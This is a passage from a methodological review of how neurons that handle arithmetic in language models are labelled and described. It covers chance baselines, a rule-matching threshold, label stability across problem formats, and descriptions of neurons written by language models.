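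The calculation could underestimate or overestimate the role of chance. Vectors that favour "three" tend to favour "Three" too, so accidental matches come in groups, and random vectors could reach high counts more often than the table predicts. But if the filter required $M$ or more matches, as Yu and Ananiadou state, and the mistake is in the count for $M=0$, chance would account for only about 300 of the 1,953.

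A control with random vectors would settle the question. These vectors should have the same overall spread of directions as real output vectors, because an attention layer may favour some number words for almost any input.

### Matching neurons to rules about numbers

Nikankin and colleagues start from activations and use an algorithm to decide whether a neuron follows a given rule. For a rule such as "the first operand ends in 8", it works as follows:

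1. Record the neuron's activation for every pair of operands.
2. Count the pairs that satisfy the rule, and call this number $k$.
3. Take the $k$ pairs that activate the neuron most.
4. Calculate the share of those $k$ pairs that satisfy the rule. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

Some rules also concern the neuron's output. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 should raise the scores of those answers. For such rules, Nikankin and colleagues multiply each activation by the score the output vector gives the correct answer, then rank the pairs by the product.

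Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on the first operand, and operands range from 0 to 99. Ten of the hundred possible first operands end in 8, so the label "ends in 8" is checked against the ten first operands that activate the neuron most. If these are 8, 18, 28, 48, 58, 78, 98, 7, 47 and 80, seven of them end in 8. The score is 0.7, so the neuron gets the label even though 38, 68 and 88 are missing from its top ten and 7, 47 and 80 are in it.

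A neuron that ranked the hundred numbers at random would get this label about once in 30,000 times. Broad rules are much easier to satisfy by chance. Half of the numbers are even, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average for "even" and reaches 0.6 about 4% of the time. The algorithm also tries many rules. It can test each of the 83 possible remainders for its divisors on either operand or the result, as well as ranges and digit patterns. A narrow label such as "ends in 8" is therefore better evidence than a broad one.

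The labels also don't describe weaker activations. In the invented example of ten neurons on a circle, lowering the threshold to 0.5 made neuron 7 respond to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. The ten numbers that activate it most all end in 7, so the algorithm would give it a perfect score for "ends in 7", even though two thirds of the numbers that activate it end in 6 or 8.

Nikankin and colleagues had no correctly labelled neurons with which to calibrate the threshold of 0.6, so they chose it by estimating by hand how many labels would be wrong and how many correct labels would be missed at different thresholds. They also acknowledge that the rules reflect patterns people find recognisable, and that a model may use others.

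This method labelled 91% of the 3,200 most influential neurons for each operation, which is a high rate, but these neurons were in layers 16 to 31 at the final token. No rate is reported for randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to know how much of the 91% is due to the large number of rules. The labels have some predictive value, since zeroing the neurons for a pattern hurt performance more on sums that fit the pattern than on other sums.

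For the first layer, they give three examples but no rate. A rate would be easy to calculate because a first-layer neuron at an operand needs testing on only 301 numbers, rather than on every pair. A researcher could run the algorithm on the roughly 140 influential first-layer neurons and on an equal number chosen at random from that layer.

### Whether labels hold in symbols, words and code

If a label describes what a neuron does, it should still apply when the same problem appears in another form. Naganna and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B by labelling neurons separately for problems written in symbols, words and code. The test, like the rest of their study, covers only the final token from layer 16 up, not the operand tokens.

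They first took the neurons that were influential in all three formats, of which there were 784 for addition. They grouped the labels into families, such as "result range" or "operand pattern", and compared each neuron's families across formats. If a neuron has the families "result range" and "result pattern" in symbols but only "result range" in code, the two sets are not identical, but their overlap is 0.5.

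On average, 30.6% of the labelled neurons had identical families in all three formats. The rate was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. The average overlap between two formats was 0.75. When Naganna and colleagues shuffled the labels among neurons, the rate for addition fell to 5.2%, so the agreement is well above chance.

The paper concludes that the neurons' roles are largely the same in all three formats. The result supports a weaker claim, that most neurons keep some of their labels but about 70% gain or lose at least one family. The families are also broad, so a neuron could move from results near 50 in one format to results near 250 in another and still count as "result range" in both.

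Labels about operands, the most relevant ones here, seem to be less stable across problem formats than labels about results. For addition in Llama-3-8B, there were 167 "operand range" labels in symbols, 96 in code and 175 in word problems, compared with 387, 389 and 411 "result range" labels.

Naganna and colleagues also found problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. So the shared neurons carry the answer in a way that works across formats. The result doesn't confirm the individual labels, because a successful transfer requires only that the neurons have the right combined effect.

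Comparing symbols with code would be too easy a test for first-layer neurons. If the token "68" is the same in both, the neuron receives nearly the same input and should respond nearly the same way. A harder test would use number words and Roman numerals, as Gould and colleagues did when they probed the first layer's whole output.

### Descriptions written by language models

Labelling by rules works only if someone has thought of the right rule. A language model can propose the description instead. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of such methods, traces the approach to Bills and colleagues, who applied it to every neuron in GPT-2 XL in 2023. One model receives passages that activate a neuron and writes a description. A second model receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The description's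 score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations.

Later methods mostly keep this structure, and many still choose the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Choosing these passages can produce a false description in two ways.

A description based on a neuron's strongest examples may be too narrow. Neuron 6,206 in Llama-3-8B is active on numbers near 17 or 170. Suppose its activation is 5 on numbers near 170 and 3 on numbers near 17. In a large body of text, the twenty strongest examples would probably all be near 170, so the description would leave out 17, even though the neuron would still write its output vector at every "17".

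The examples that activate a neuron most strongly may share a property that the neuron doesn't respond to. If many of them come from price lists, a description based on them may mention prices, even though the neuron responds to the same numbers in dates and sums.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* provides evidence of the first problem. For 150 random neurons in layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the study compared descriptions based on the channels in a neuron's weights with descriptions from a 2024 method based on the strongest activations. Another language model judged which description better explained why a given passage activated the neuron. The weight-based descriptions had their largest advantage on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they were judged better in 63% to 69% of the comparisons.

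The same study also tests descriptions more directly, without relying on a judge's preference. A language model reads a description and writes 40 new passages that match it and 40 that do not. The description passes if the matching passages activate the neuron significantly more on average. This test can expose the mistaken description about prices, because new passages about prices without the right numbers would not activate the neuron.

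The next table compares the pass rates of channel descriptions, descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features, and a random baseline. For the autoencoder, it shows the result from the better of two ways of writing the descriptions.

| Model and layer | Channels | Autoencoder features | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% |
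| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% |

The only early layer in the study is layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B. Descriptions of its neurons are clearly better than chance, but more than half of them fail. The study suggests that early neurons may have more distributed representations, although layer 18 of the same model has almost the same score.

The test is also fairly easy to pass, since the neuron only has to be more active on average. The description "numbers near 170" would pass the test for neuron 6,206 even though it leaves out 17. The researchers also tried a simpler method, repeatedly taking the top tokens from a neuron's weight vector, but it did no better than chance in Gemma-2-2B. Readable tokens in a neuron's weights are therefore a poor guide to what activates it.

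### What a description of an early neuron has to include

In *ADAG*, a follow-up to their work on tracing sums through neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and estimated how much of each neuron's strongest activations came from the eight preceding tokens. These nearby tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. This supports describing first-layer number neurons by the tokens that activate them, but a neuron in layer 11 or 12 may need a description that includes more of the context.

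Describing what early neurons do is harder. In each layer, Arora and colleagues looked for the neuron that contributed most to the correct next token in ordinary text. In layer 0, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. The tokens an early neuron favours at its own position therefore may not reveal its main effect, as Yu and Ananiadou found for neurons at the operands.

To include such distant effects, Arora and colleagues described groups of neurons by the input tokens they depend on and the output tokens they promote or suppress. They scored the descriptions by the correlation between predicted and actual effects. For eight groups that people had already picked out in the question about Dallas, a language model's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For outputs, the model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison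 favours the model, because the researchers kept the best of its 20 attempts for each group.

None of these scores is specifically for early neurons that process operands. Numbers would suit this kind of scoring well because a researcher can test every number token instead of relying on a sample of text. For each proposed description, one could calculate what share of the neuron's total activation falls on numbers that fit it, and how many numbers that fit it fail to activate the neuron. The first figure would be below 100% for "numbers near 170" because that description leaves out 17, which also activates the neuron.

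Unusual tokens could help distinguish between descriptions of a neuron that fit ordinary numbers equally well. For example, neuron 7,101 in the first layer of Llama-3-8B may respond to numbers greater than 100 or to any three-digit token. The model's vocabulary contains tokens such as "063" and "084", which have three digits but represent numbers below 100. If "063" activates the neuron as strongly as "163" does, "greater than 100" is the wrong description.
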